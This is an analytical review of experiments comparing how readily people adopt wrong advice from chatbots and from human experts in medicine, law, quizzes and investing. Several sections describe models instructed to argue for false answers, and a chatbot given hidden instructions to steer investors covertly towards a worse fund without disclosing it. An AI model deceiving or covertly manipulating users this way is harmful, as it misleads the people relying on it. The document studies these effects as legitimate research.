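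The study compared wrong advice from a model with ordinary advice from doctors. A full comparison would need right and wrong answers from each source, but the study included no doctors' answers chosen for being wrong. It therefore doesn't show whether people trust a chatbot's errors as much as an expert's, or more.

Without ratings of doctors' wrong answers, the results are compatible with two interpretations. If participants had rated those answers just as highly as the doctors' ordinary ones, the problem would be that lay people can't recognise bad medical advice from anybody, and chatbots would matter mainly because so many people consult them. If participants had rated them much lower, something about the way GPT-3 writes would be keeping readers from noticing its mistakes.

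The study offers some evidence on whether readers can tell good answers from bad ones from the same source, because it included both accurate and inaccurate answers from GPT-3. The accurate answers clearly outscored the doctors' on most measures and the inaccurate ones did not, which suggests that readers noticed some difference in quality. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of GPT-3 answers may not differ reliably from each other even if only one differs significantly from the doctors'. Even if readers did notice a difference, they did not rate the inaccurate answers below the doctors'.

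The doctors' answers were also not a very demanding standard. According to PsyPost's report, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*, doctors usually write on such forums voluntarily and probably aimed to be useful rather than thorough. Thoroughness matters a lot to readers. In a systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), readers often judged language models' answers more complete or helpful than physicians', especially on general medical questions, and the models' answers tended to be longer. A wrong answer can be just as long and detailed as a right one, so a reader who judges by completeness will often approve of it.

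Saying one would follow advice is also different from following it. Participants had no symptoms of their own, and agreeing had no consequences for them. A somewhat more realistic test is to make people choose what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) did this by asking 1,298 participants to identify the condition and decide on a course of action in ten medical scenarios.

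GPT-3 is also long out of date. Current models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, so people who consult them should see fewer errors of the kind that Shekar and colleagues used. Readers would probably not catch a larger share of the remaining errors, because newer models write at least as fluently and their mistakes are likely to be on harder questions.

### Lawyers and ChatGPT on English planning disputes and other legal problems

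*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 fluent English speakers living in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, inspired by questions on an internet forum. Three lawyers, each a specialist in one of these areas, answered the problems, as did ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they "would feel confident acting on the advice provided".

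In the first experiment, 50 participants did not know who had written each answer. They gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 saw the true source above each answer, and their averages were 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 78 new participants saw the answers without labels and again preferred ChatGPT's advice, though by less (7.08 against 6.82).

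The preference for the unlabelled ChatGPT text is therefore fairly well established for this set of answers. There is much less evidence that labels remove it. The difference in the gap between the two groups was only just significant (p = .04), and a Bayesian analysis of the same data gave barely any evidence for it. If the effect is real, it came mostly from the ratings of the lawyers' answers, which were 0.56 points higher with labels than without, compared with 0.19 points for ChatGPT's. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that participants felt they ought to trust a lawyer's answer once they knew who wrote it.

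Participants in the third experiment tried to identify the source. Given one text of each kind, a typical participant would have ranked them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was reliably better than chance, unlike in the medical study, but readers were still often mistaken about whose advice they preferred.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length does not explain the preference. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on an index based on long words and long sentences. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. Another possible explanation is that lawyers hedge more. One tenant asked about a landlord who had allowed a dog and then pointed to a "no pets" clause. The lawyer explained why a spoken promise might not change a written lease and when it still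 could. Three lawyers are also a small sample of the profession. They worked unpaid, one was an author of the study, and they had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which lawyers seldom do for clients.

These experiments are often more relevant to how much people value advice than to whether they adopt wrong advice. The researchers planted no mistakes and did not check whether either side's advice was correct. They considered accuracy irrelevant to their question, which was what advice people were willing to act on. But whether a preference for ChatGPT is worrying depends on whether its advice was as good as the lawyers'.

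At least some of the advice must have been poor, because the two sources sometimes contradicted each other. In one problem, a council had rejected a homeowner's coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park. A homeowner who followed the wrong advice might give up a fence that the law allows or have to take down one that it doesn't. In another problem, someone referred to a section of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed this meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that act prohibits. ChatGPT repeated the name as given and explained the supposed offence.

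No participant could have spotted such a contradiction, because each saw only one answer to each problem. If lawyers graded all 36 answers, we could see whether participants were less confident when the advice was wrong, separately for ChatGPT and for the lawyers. This would not require new participants, because the answers and ratings are public. But with one specialist per subject, the lawyers' answers may contain too few errors for us to learn much.

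### Linguists, students and ChatGPT on AI-written news

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured how participants used advice and paid them according to their accuracy. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 short news articles in Japanese. People had written ten, the early language model GPT-2 had written ten, and the rest began with human writing and continued with GPT-2's. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw somebody else's estimate, and answered again. The advice was only a number, so its wording could not influence them.

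In 2023 and 2024, 45 students received estimates from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 42 received estimates from fellow students. The first group gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59, and the second gave their peers' advice 0.33. In 2025 Fu and Hanaki repeated the ChatGPT condition with new students and added a group that received estimates from university linguists. The average weight was 0.51 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.55 for the linguists'. Another group gave an average weight of 0.32 to advice from earlier students.

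The comparison within 2025 suggests that people prefer experts to a chatbot, while comparing the linguists with the first ChatGPT group would suggest the opposite. The 2025 comparison is fairer because both groups followed the same procedure in the same year. Fu and Hanaki report both differences as significant, but their tests seem to treat a student's 30 answers as independent, which overstates the certainty. Their regressions allow for repeated answers by the same student, and the standard errors there imply that the 2025 gap of about 0.05 has a standard error of roughly the same size. The gap between the linguists and the earlier ChatGPT group is no more certain. However, the preference for either ChatGPT or the linguists over fellow students is several times its standard error.

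So the results support a stable preference for ChatGPT over peers in this task, but no stable ranking of ChatGPT and experts. The weight students gave ChatGPT's advice also changed, rising between November 2023 and October 2024 and then falling in 2025. Their reported use of ChatGPT kept rising, from 1.2 to 2.1 to 3.0 days a week, so greater familiarity did not consistently lead to more reliance. Fu and Hanaki think changing beliefs about AI are the main explanation, but in 2025 they also asked students before the task, rather than after it, whether AI or humans would do better. That may have made students think harder about whom to trust.

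The advice varied a good deal in quality, and none of the advisers was very accurate. ChatGPT's and the fellow students' estimates were both off by 28 points on average, and the linguists' by 31. Answering 50% every time would have been off by 40 points on average. The linguists, unlike the students, had no financial incentive to be accurate, so this is not a fair measure of their ability. Still, participants gave the linguists' advice far more weight than their peers' advice, even though the linguists' was, if anything, slightly worse.

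The linguists were also no more accurate than the students they advised, whose first estimates were off by about 30 points. Following the advice to some extent still made sense, because averaging two people's estimates partly cancels out their errors. Students who heard from linguists reduced their average error by about 3 points. Those who heard from fellow students reduced theirs by only 1 to 2 points, because they largely ignored advice that would have helped them.

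Linguists and ChatGPT were both sometimes right and sometimes far off, so the experiment comes closer than the medical and legal studies to covering all four combinations of adviser (human expert or chatbot) and advice (right or wrong). Fu and Hanaki's regressions imply the following weights for an estimate that was exactly right and for one that was 50 points off.

| Source of the estimate | Weight when 50 points out | Weight when exactly right |
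| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 2023–24 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Linguists, 2025 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Earlier students, 2025 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Students gave bad estimates almost as much weight as perfect ones, whether the estimates came from ChatGPT or from experts. The link between accuracy and weight was weak but real, and it did not differ significantly between the two sources. Students therefore seem to have adopted experts' errors about as readily as ChatGPT's. They had little chance of telling good estimates from bad ones, since the advice was only a number, with no reasoning to check, and they did not learn the right answers until the end.

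The linguists' errors were honest mistakes on a task that almost everyone finds difficult. A doctor's wrong recommendation comes with reasons, and a patient may know something that contradicts those reasons. The table cannot show whether patients would notice the error, or would notice sooner if a chatbot made the same sort of mistake.

### Wrong answers that professionals wrote

Researchers could use real professional errors to fill the missing cell in medicine. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025), clinical experts and a language model answered questions about radiation treatment for cancer. A reviewer judged 19 of the clinicians' 150 answers (13%) and 8 of the model's 50 (16%) potentially harmful, which was not a significant difference. Physicians who weren't told the source of the answers identified it correctly for 78% of the clinicians' answers and 72%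 of the model's, much better than lay readers did with legal advice.

Showing those 27 answers to patients, mixed with safe answers from both sources, would be close to the experiment that Shekar and colleagues did not run. The study instead measured what qualified readers thought of the answers.

Qualified readers do not always prefer the chatbot. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians and a chatbot answered questions about drug treatment, and three evaluators with different levels of expertise compared the answers. Each preferred the physicians' answer in at least 68 of 70 cases. They also reported factual errors in answers from both sources, but far more often in the chatbot's:

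| Evaluator | Physicians' answers with errors | Chatbot's answers with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| Advanced | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Expert | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The beginner reported about four fifths as many faulty chatbot answers as the expert did, but only a third as many faulty physician answers. If the expert was right, physicians' mistakes may have been harder for a less experienced reader to spot than chatbots' mistakes. People usually worry about the opposite, that chatbots are especially good at making errors sound plausible.

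The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, with one evaluator at each level and four reported errors in one cell. The evaluators also agreed poorly about which answers contained errors, so the beginner may have flagged different answers from the expert, including some that were correct. But the pattern shows why a fair comparison needs professional and chatbot errors that are equally serious and equally easy to detect. If the physicians' errors were subtle dosing mistakes and the chatbot's were obvious contradictions, people could adopt more of the physicians' errors without trusting physicians more than chatbots.

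## Chatbots and lay people assigned to argue for wrong answers

Unlike a written answer, an adviser in a live conversation can respond to a participant's doubts. To study this, experimenters give a chatbot or a person an answer to defend and a few minutes to persuade a participant. They decide at random whether the answer is right or wrong, so the adviser's own judgment doesn't affect which participants hear bad advice. In the two main experiments, the human advisers were lay people, not experts.

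### Five conversations with GPT-5 or another participant

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues directly compared human and chatbot advisers. Americans recruited online first answered 24 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Some then became advisers. The others had five conversations of up to five minutes each, either with one of these advisers or with OpenAI's GPT-5. After each conversation, they answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

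The researchers picked questions on which each participant had felt especially confident. In the four introductory conversations, the adviser defended the right answer either every time or half the time. In the final one, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the right answer if the participant had been wrong and for the wrong answer if the participant had been right.

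There were 263 final conversations, 140 with GPT-5 and 123 with people. Before the adviser argued against their answer, participants were 90% confident in it on average. Based on the chance baseline, only about 5% of them would have switched without persuasion.

The choice of questions may have made wrong answers look somewhat easier to defend than they are. Jones and colleagues dropped six questions they had used in earlier experiments, including the one about the sourdough starter, because the model had abandoned its assigned answer most often on those six.

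### More errors adopted from the model

Participants gave the adviser's answer after 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with people. These figures include conversations in which the participant agreed with the adviser from the start, but GPT-5 was also much more persuasive than people when participants initially disagreed. In first conversations, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while people persuaded 50%.

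The table shows how often participants followed right and wrong answers in the final conversations. The last two columns are d′ and the criterion, calculated from the published rates.

| Adviser | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Participants adopted almost twice as many deliberately wrong answers from GPT-5 as from people. In each case, they had started with the right answer and felt sure of it.

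Jones and colleagues use the term "truth advantage" for how much more often an adviser persuades when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. It was 32 percentage points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5. Taken at face value, this means that participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they talked to the model. Their d′ was also lower with the model.

However, the truth advantage did not differ significantly between the two kinds of adviser (p = .271). Each percentage in the table comes from only 60 or 70 conversations, so the difference in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.33, almost as large as the difference. The difference in the criterion is much more certain, at about three and a half times its standard error. The experiment gives good evidence that participants were more willing to follow GPT-5 in general, but only weak evidence that they were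 worse at spotting its errors.

This readiness reduced accuracy because half of the answers that advisers argued for were wrong. About 58% of the participants who talked to GPT-5 ended up with the correct answer, compared with 66% of those who talked to a person. If participants kept following advice at the same rates, GPT-5 would become the more useful adviser once it was right in more than about 70% of disagreements. It would probably be right more often than that on questions like these if nobody told it to defend wrong answers.

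### A good track record helped only the model

GPT-5 was much more persuasive in the final conversation if it had been right more often in the four introductory ones. It won the final conversation 90% of the time if it had been right in all four, but only 55% of the time if it had been right in two. For people, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of earlier accuracy differed significantly between GPT-5 and people (p = .002).

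A good record made participants very likely to adopt GPT-5's wrong answers too. Jones and colleagues do not report adoption rates separately for right and wrong answers, but about half of the final answers were wrong, and participants adopted 90% of the final answers overall. Even if every answer they rejected was wrong, they still adopted about 80% of the wrong ones.

Despite the gap between 90% and 55%, participants were inclined to believe GPT-5 from the outset. In the group where it was right half the time, it won 74% of the disagreements in first conversations. A perfect record raised its success from there, and a mixed record lowered it. The evidence for the rise is weak, since it was just significant in one comparison (p = .041) and not significant in another that used all the first conversations (p = .098).

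It is less obvious why a perfect record did not help the human advisers. Participants did notice it, because they estimated afterwards that advisers with a perfect record had said fewer incorrect things. But they rated only the models with such a record as more reliable and persuasive.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers' explanations may have undermined their record. A participant might learn that her adviser had been right about which way a helium balloon moves in an accelerating car, but remember being told that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Consistent with this idea, one-line hints without explanations did benefit from a good record in an earlier experiment. Alternatively, people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its past performance as a better guide.

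If poor explanations were the problem, the result would not carry over to experts. A physicist who had been right four times would usually have given good reasons each time, so participants might have trusted her as much as they trusted GPT-5, even when she was wrong.

### A quiz with bonuses for persuasion

Jones and colleagues paid people for taking part, not for persuading anyone, so the human advisers had little reason to try hard. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human advisers an incentive to persuade in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The team has since revised the paper, changed the order of its authors and retitled it *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The new version reports the original experiment and a follow-up.

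In the original experiment, 888 Americans took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human adviser and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, a random draw determined whether the adviser had to argue for the correct or incorrect answer. The 50 most persuasive human advisers each earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee, and the most accurate quiz takers could earn the same. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

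Liu and colleagues compared the quiz takers' accuracy with that of the people who worked alone.

| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human advisers did when it argued for the right answer, and hurt them more when it argued for a wrong one. The advisers argued for wrong answers about half the time, so the help and harm nearly cancelled out. Averaging the two columns gives scores of 69% for quiz takers with Claude and 70% both for those with a human adviser and for those who worked alone.

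Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. They followed human advisers' advice 85% and 35% of the time, respectively. Claude's lead in percentage points was larger for wrong answers, but this exaggerates the difference because there was little room to improve on 85% for right ones. On the 42 questions that were neither very easy nor very hard, the odds of following the adviser were 1.54 times higher with Claude for right answers and 1.64 times higher for wrong ones.

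Claude thus made people more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, by about the same factor. These results don't show that people were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the d′ values in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where the difference in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong was uncertain but the difference in their general willingness to follow advice was clear.

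The raw rates in the two experiments are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues did not ask for an answer before the chat, so a quiz taker who "followed" wrong advice may have already believed the wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers offered in the quiz were also absurd, such as "Lassie Armstrong" as the first person on the moon and "New Tasmania" as a country southeast of Australia.

About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew the answers to these, so a "wrong" answer meant one that went against the recent trend. On the other questions, quiz takers followed wrong advice from Claude 40% of the time and wrong advice from people 28% of the time. Claude's wrong advice lowered their accuracy on these questions by roughly 19 percentage points compared with working alone, and people's wrong advice lowered it by about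 9.

The follow-up used a different model, DeepSeek v3, but no new human advisers. On question types that both experiments included, quiz takers followed DeepSeek's wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 28% for the human advisers in the first experiment (p = .013). They did not follow DeepSeek's right advice significantly more often than the human advisers' right advice. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of quiz takers took part at different times, and the researchers could not randomly assign them to a model or a person.

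Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point with each later one, while people's persuasiveness did not change. Most of the decline came from wrong answers, which quiz takers accepted from Claude less and less often.

They did this even though the researchers revealed the correct answers only at the end. Many questions were about things people know, such as the capital of Australia, so quiz takers could spot an adviser's error themselves. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed 61% of its later advice, compared with 73% otherwise. There was no such drop with human advisers. On the harder reasoning questions that Jones and colleagues used, people learned to distrust a bad model only when they were told the answers.

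### Longer messages and firmer claims

The models wrote much more than the people did. In the quiz, Claude averaged 70 words per conversation and human advisers averaged 14. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, although both sent messages in about the same number and at similar intervals. Longer messages have room for more reasons, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute an AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders largely to the amount of information it supplies. Coached experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and message length.

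Length may not fully explain Claude's lead. When Liu and colleagues tested several features of the quiz conversations together, Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" best accounted for its lead. People hedged more, with words like "maybe" and "probably". But word counts cannot show that confident language caused the difference, since it may accompany other things that make a message convincing. DeepSeek used such emphatic words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

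Jones and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, to label the strategies in all the conversations from their four experiments, after checking its labels against those of human raters. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, while people used it in 13% of theirs. Mathematics was not among the strategies that reliably predicted success, although it seems a natural advantage on questions about physics and probability.

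Models were more likely to persuade participants whom they complimented in their first message, even after accounting for how the participants had opened the conversation. But flattery can explain little of GPT-5's lead over people, because GPT-5 flattered participants in only about 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor GPT-4.5 on the same questions. The labelling scheme was based on conversations with models, so it may have missed whatever human advisers do well.

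When arguing for wrong answers, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations and people did in 88%. The gap was much wider when the answer was right, with GPT-5 making false statements in about 5% of conversations and people in 35%. GPT-5's false statements in these conversations were usually slips inside a sound argument. Nearly half of the slips came from a single question, which asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than our planet would be at the same size. In those conversations, GPT-5 gave Mount Everest several times its real height. People defending right answers often invented facts, and one wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall".

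For a participant who could check every statement, a false one would therefore have been a stronger sign of a wrong answer when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from a person. If advisers argued for right and wrong answers equally often, an answer that GPT-5 supported with a false statement would be wrong about 95% of the time, compared with about 72% for a human adviser. Yet participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the adviser was GPT-5 than when it was a person, and may have been worse. Presumably they could not check most of what GPT-5 told them in five minutes without looking anything up.

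Persistence also mattered, but not enough to explain the gap. People gave up their assigned answer in 39 of 614 conversations, often in their first message, while GPT-5 never did in 702. Some other people never properly argued for theirs. Leaving out these conversations raises people's success rate with wrong answers only from 34% to 37%, counting first and final conversations together.

Participants' beliefs about who was advising them seem to have had little effect. Jones and colleagues called the adviser only "an advisor", but 94% of the participants who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, with 53% thinking they had talked to an AI. In the quiz, 91% recognised Claude as an AI and 51% mistook a person for one.

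Because only some participants mistook the human advisers for chatbots, these mistakes allow a rough comparison like the one in experiments with false labels. In both experiments, human advisers did no better when participants took them for an AI, as they should have if people simply deferred to anything they believed was an AI. In Jones and colleagues' final conversations, human advisers succeeded about half the time whether participants took them for a human or an AI. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who are mistaken for chatbots may write differently from those who are not.

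### Reluctant liars and mistaken experts

Jones and colleagues suspect that planted errors are less persuasive than honest ones. They can partly test this because the human advisers had answered all the questions before the conversations began. In the final conversations, advisers who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. Those who argued for their own first answer succeeded 56% of the time if it was right and 43% if it was wrong.

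People were therefore least persuasive when they defended a false answer they had rejected. Apart from the awkwardness of lying, they may have been unable to think of good arguments. Their success in defending true answers they had first rejected is more surprising. Having to defend an answer may have made them reconsider it. If it was true, some may have come to see why, and could then explain it to someone who had made the same mistake.

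The difference between 43% and 26% is not firm evidence that sincerity helps, because each figure rests on only about 30 conversations. The questions may also have differed. A wrong answer that an adviser sincerely defends has already fooled her, so other people probably find it more plausible than one she knows is wrong.

Even so, these figures weaken the case that people are better at catching human errors than a chatbot's. d′ is about 0.33 for advisers who argued for their own first answer, slightly below the 0.44 for GPT-5, and about 1.29 for those who argued against it. The apparently better discrimination with human advisers thus comes entirely from conversations in which the advisers defended an answer they had not believed. When adviser and participant had genuinely disagreed, people had no significant truth advantage (p = .449).

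Liu and colleagues told every adviser the correct answer, except on the forecasting questions. Wrong advice on the other questions was therefore deliberate, so the quiz cannot help to separate honest mistakes from lies. The bonus gave human advisers a reason to lie persuasively. One of them, who had to deny that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, claimed that the ship was the Terrier and that its builder had named it after his favorite breed of dog. Claude told another quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

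A mistaken expert would believe her answer, unlike a reluctant liar. She could also support it better than a sincere lay person, with the kind of detailed, technical argument that GPT-5 produced and most of the human advisers could not. Participants might well adopt her wrong answers more than 43% of the time, and perhaps as often as they adopted GPT-5's, which was 63%. To find out, researchers could give specialists difficult questions in their own field and let them argue for the answers they chose, right or wrong. A chatbot would then defend the same answers to other participants.

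## Chatbots and professional advisers promoting the worse investment

Conversations between lay people cannot show how often investors, patients or clients would adopt a professional's wrong advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) included working financial advisers. Participants chose between two funds, one of which was certain to pay more. An adviser promoted one fund, picked at random, so the advice was wrong about half the time.

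### Why one fund is always worse

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. She first chose an amount from 15 to 100 units to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Two providers sold such a fund, and she saw their exact fees only after making this choice. Both funds tracked the same fictitious index, which had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and otherwise fell by 10%.

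Provider A deducted an order commission of 2 units from every payment and a management fee of 9% from the final value. Provider B's order commission was 6 units and its management fee 3%. If x is the amount invested per period, then

payout from the fund = (x − order commission) × (1 − management fee) × G

where G depends only on how the index moves. G is the same for both providers, so it has no bearing on which of them pays more. They pay the same when 0.91(x − 2) = 0.97(x − 6), which gives x = 66.7. Below that amount A is better, and above it B is better.

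| Invested per period | Provider A, before multiplying by G | Provider B, before multiplying by G | Better provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The better fund pays more in every possible market, so economists say it dominates the other, and no attitude to risk justifies choosing the worse one. The planted advice is therefore more clearly wrong than in most experiments on financial advice, where a poor recommendation might still suit somebody.

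Choosing the wrong provider also cost little. The average value of G is about 11, so an investor lost roughly 4 pence by choosing wrongly if she invested 45 units per period and 6 pence if she invested 100. Participants had an incentive to choose well, but it was too small to make many people do the calculation.

### Advice from chatbots, lay people and professionals

Greubel and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 talked to a neutrally presented chatbot, 600 to a chatbot presented as their bank's, 600 to a lay person and 200 to a professional financial adviser.

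Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and had access to the fees and the amount invested. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model for the better provider, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. In the experiment, the chatbots had hidden instructions to steer the investor subtly towards the assigned provider, never to reveal this, and to answer in no more than three short sentences. Human advisers received no such instructions, but earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned provider.

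The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund. It combines the two chatbots, whose results were very similar.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 88.6% | 34.8% |
| Professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |

When the adviser promoted the worse fund, 65% of investors advised by a chatbot chose it, compared with 62% of those advised by a professional and 51% of those advised by a lay person. Without advice, 36% chose it.

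The chatbots' lead over lay advisers is well established. The bank's chatbot beat them by 13.6 percentage points when promoting the worse fund and by 9.9 when promoting the better one (p < .01 for both). The comparisons with professionals are much less certain. The gap between chatbots and professionals was 3.6 points for wrong advice, which was not significant, and 6.4 points for right advice, which was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. The professionals' lead over lay people was 10.4 points for wrong advice, also significant only at the 10% level, and 2.1 points for right advice, which was not significant.

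Greubel and colleagues planned the professional group as exploratory and kept it small, because only about 2,400 people on Prolific listed the job and investors would have had to wait too long for a partner. That left about 100 investors for each direction of advice. The results are compatible with investors adopting anywhere from 7 percentage points fewer to 14 points more of the chatbots' errors than of the professionals'. They cautiously conclude that AI advice remains more persuasive than professional advice, but their data on wrong advice hardly support even this cautious conclusion.

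### More following, but no worse discrimination

Greubel and colleagues do not report d′, but it can be calculated from their percentages. Investors did not choose a fund before the conversation, so the rates of following advice include people who would have chosen the promoted fund anyway. If the group without advice had been assigned a recommendation they never saw, their choices would have matched it 63.7% of the time when it was right and 36.3% when it was wrong.

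| Adviser | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Standard error of d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 89% | 65% | 0.81 | 0.08 | −0.80 |
| Professional | 82% | 62% | 0.63 | 0.19 | −0.61 |
| Lay person | 80% | 51% | 0.82 | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| None | 64% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Investors were equally good at telling right advice from wrong whether it came from a chatbot or a lay person, with a d′ of about 0.8 for both. Their criterion, which reflects how readily they followed advice whether it was right or wrong, differed between the two by about five standard errors. Chatbots therefore seem to have had more influence than lay advisers because investors were readier to follow them, whatever they recommended. This agrees with the quiz experiment and adds to the doubt about GPT-5's lower d′ in the conversations about reasoning questions.

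With professionals, d′ was about 0.6. This differs from the chatbots' d′ by less than the standard error of the difference, 0.21, so the results don't establish whether professionals' errors are harder to detect or just as easy. The evidence for a difference in criterion is a little stronger, at 1.8 standard errors.

The values of d′ are also all close to 0.7, the value for investors who had no advice. If investors had kept their unaided judgment and added a fixed preference for whatever the chatbot promoted, they would have followed 87% of its right advice and 67% of its wrong advice, which is almost what happened. So investors seem to have learned little from the conversations about whether the chatbot was recommending the right fund. Because it promoted the worse fund about half the time, its help and harm cancelled out, and 63% of the investors who talked to a chatbot chose the better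 fund.

One reason may be that an adviser can defend either fund without saying anything false. "B has the lower management fee" is true even for investors who should choose A. Unlike GPT-5 when it defended wrong answers to reasoning questions, an adviser could give a true but incomplete argument, and an investor could tell it was misleading only by doing the calculation.

### How fair the comparison with professionals is

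The professional advisers in this experiment were people who had selected "financial advisor" as their role on Prolific. Greubel and colleagues did not check their qualifications, and some may have had little experience with index funds. Investors read that the adviser was registered on Prolific as a professional, which is less reassuring than a licence or an office at a bank.

The task also gave professionals little chance to use what they know. The index was fictitious, the fees were unusual, and the client was a stranger who usually sent a single message. An adviser who meets clients in person can ask about their circumstances and build trust over years. These limitations probably made the professionals less persuasive than they would be at work, so clients might adopt more than 62% of their own adviser's errors.

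Human advisers could also forgo their £2.50 commission and recommend the better fund, whereas the chatbot was instructed never to deviate from its assigned provider. Greubel and colleagues do not report how often advisers did this. If any did, some investors counted as resisting a human's wrong advice had actually received right advice. Other advisers may have given wrong advice by mistake rather than deliberately, since more than a third of investors chose the worse fund unaided.

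Investors with human advisers knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice, while those with the neutral chatbot read about no such bonus. This could have made human advice less persuasive, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the bank's chatbot also came with a warning about a bonus. The two warnings were not quite equivalent, though, because the human adviser would receive the bonus personally, while the bank's bonus went to another participant who took no part in the conversation.

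The groups took part on different days and differed in composition. For example, 38% of the investors without advice were from Africa, compared with 16% of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the main results, but Greubel and colleagues report only unadjusted comparisons for the professionals.

A larger experiment with experts makes it more plausible that chatbots are somewhat more persuasive than professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues had 56 elite debaters try to change people's opinions on policy in 1,030 text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. However, the policy questions had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether people detect an expert's errors better than an AI's.

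### Investors who chose well without help

Among investors who put in at least 67 units per period, for whom fund B was better, 88% chose the better fund on their own. The share was 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted the worse fund and only 48% when a chatbot did. In the University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Greubel says that biased AI recommendations can lead astray even people who would have made excellent decisions on their own.

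These investors did score higher on financial literacy, but their excellent decisions may have been partly luck. Among investors who put in less, for whom A was better, only 28% chose correctly without advice, and the other 72% also chose B. Greubel and colleagues mention that investors may have followed a familiar rule, to pick the fund with the lower management fee, which gives the right answer for large investments and the wrong one for small ones. If many did so, the chatbot often led investors to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to work, rather than a sound calculation.

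Investors with more financial knowledge seem to have resisted bad advice without resisting good advice, although the effect was small compared with the chatbot's. Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer on a four-question literacy test was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better fund, after adjusting for which provider was better and other characteristics. The association was not significant when the chatbot promoted the better fund.

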